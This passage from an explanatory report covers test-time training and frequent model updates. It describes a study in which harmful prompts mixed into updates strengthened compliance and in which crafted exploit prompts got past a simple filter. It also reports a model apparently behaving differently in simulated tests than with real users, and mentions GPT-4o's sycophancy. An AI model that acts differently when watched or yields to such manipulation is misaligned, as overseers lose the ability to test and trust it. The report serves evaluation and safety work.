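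### What updates during use can reinforce

In test-time training, the model learns from whatever prompts people send, including harmful ones, whereas in ordinary RLHF the developer chooses the training prompts. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed other kinds of prompt into the maths questions.

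When TTRL used only maths questions, the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests mostly stayed about the same. When the mixture included harmful requests, TTRL tended to strengthen the model's existing tendency to refuse or comply. Models that usually refused came to refuse more, and in one case a model that usually complied came to comply more. The vote rewards agreement among replies, whether or not the common reply is good.

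When Khattar and colleagues mixed in ordinary, harmless instructions, all five models also became more likely to comply with harmful requests, in some cases only slightly. The researchers suggest that the updates reinforced compliance in general.

The extra prompts also reduced the benefit for maths. One Qwen model's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 37.7% with maths questions alone, but only to 32–36% when the mixture included harmful requests. Prompts written to exploit the updates did more damage, and a simple filter didn't stop them. The study is a preprint on small models and one method, so it doesn't show how a large commercial system with better safeguards would behave.

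### Are training and inference merging?

Some researchers now describe the separation between training and inference as temporary. A November 2026 paper, covered in the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), calls it "a limit of our tools". In the paper's experiments, a 27-billion-parameter model received its own weights and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off, and could propose edits to the weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The evidence covers one model family, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

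The systems in this section do cover a wide range of update speeds.

| System | Source of the reward | When feedback reaches the weights | Who gets the updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Many signals, including user ratings | About every two months | All users |
| Composer | Users' responses | About every five hours | Later users |
| Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Later users |
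| TTRL | Votes among the model's own answers | After each batch of questions | The run itself, and anyone who later uses the weights |
| TTT-Discover | A program's score | After every 512 attempts | The run on that problem |

Cursor's method and TTT-Discover differ in their rewards and goals as well as their speed. Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it, and its updates carry over to later users. TTT-Discover updates after fewer attempts, but nobody needs its weights once the problem is finished.

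Sampling and updating also remain separate steps in all five systems. Even in TTT-Discover, the weights stay fixed while the model writes an attempt and change only after the batch of attempts is complete. An older technique, dynamic evaluation, updates the weights partway through a text by training the model on each stretch before it predicts the next, but it uses the next-token loss from pre-training rather than a reward.

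Niu and colleagues distinguish methods that change a model's state from those that use more computation on an answer, but say the boundary isn't strict. TTRL belongs to both groups because it uses computation to generate 64 answers, then changes the weights based on a vote among them. A system can therefore alternate very quickly between using more computation and changing its state, and can do both for one problem, though this doesn't show that any particular product does.

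### What is known about chat products

As of late 2026, the best-documented pattern for widely used chat products is still a series of separate releases. Jain described a named release every few months as the norm for most providers in 2025, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most AI systems remain static after deployment. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits this description.

Other companies may be updating models more often. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory, whose customers include Nvidia and the legal software company Harvey, sells a platform that automatically retrains open models on feedback from a company's own work. Basenor's shop blog post *Grok 4.20 Is Live* repeats an unverified claim that xAI's chat model improves weekly from real-world use. Even with weekly updates, the weights would stay fixed during almost every conversation.

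There is no good public evidence that a major chat product changes its shared weights in the middle of a conversation. But Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only what the leading laboratories publish, so some may be updating their models faster in private. Memories stored as text can also affect a model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI found that in some cases these memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

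### Testing a model that will soon be replaced

A test result applies to the checkpoint that was tested. A careful outside evaluation can reasonably take two weeks, and a product with a new release every five hours goes through about 67 checkpoints in that time. By the time the evaluators publish, nobody is using the version they tested. Their results are still useful if later versions behave similarly, but someone has to check that they do.

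Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Suppose every release lowers accuracy on some task by 0.1 points. On a test of 1,000 questions with accuracy near 80%, chance produces errors of about 1.3 points, so no single comparison would reveal the drop. After 144 releases over 30 days, accuracy would have fallen by about 14 points. Developers can catch this by also comparing new checkpoints with a fixed older one, much as the KL penalty in RLHF compares the model being trained with a fixed reference model.

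Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 144 checkpoints a month, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about seven harmless checkpoints will fail each month. Loosening the threshold to avoid delaying harmless releases will also let more real faults through.

The tests need to measure something other than the reward. Cursor's A/B test counted dissatisfied messages and edits that stayed in the code, which are close to the responses it trains on. An improvement in those numbers shows that training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about other changes, such as whether the code has become less secure. Cursor noticed the needless clarifying questions because its staff also tracked how often Composer made edits.

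A model may also behave differently in automated tests than it does with users. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently as a result. A checkpoint could therefore pass a simulated test and still cause problems in use. Releasing it to a few users first would help if the company waits long enough to see the effects.

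Human judgement is hard to fit into a five-hour cycle. With GPT-4o, the expert testers' unease was the only warning before release. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. These measures suit a company that releases a model every two months, but one that releases several a day would have to choose which checkpoints people examine and keep old ones ready so that it can quickly reverse a bad update.

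Test-time training poses a different problem because the final weights don't exist until someone uses the system. An evaluator can test the starting model, but Khattar and colleagues found that the prompts it later received could make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. The evaluator therefore has to run the update procedure on many streams of prompts, including hostile ones, and test the resulting models. Discarding the updated weights after each session limits how far a bad update can spread, but it also loses whatever the model learned.
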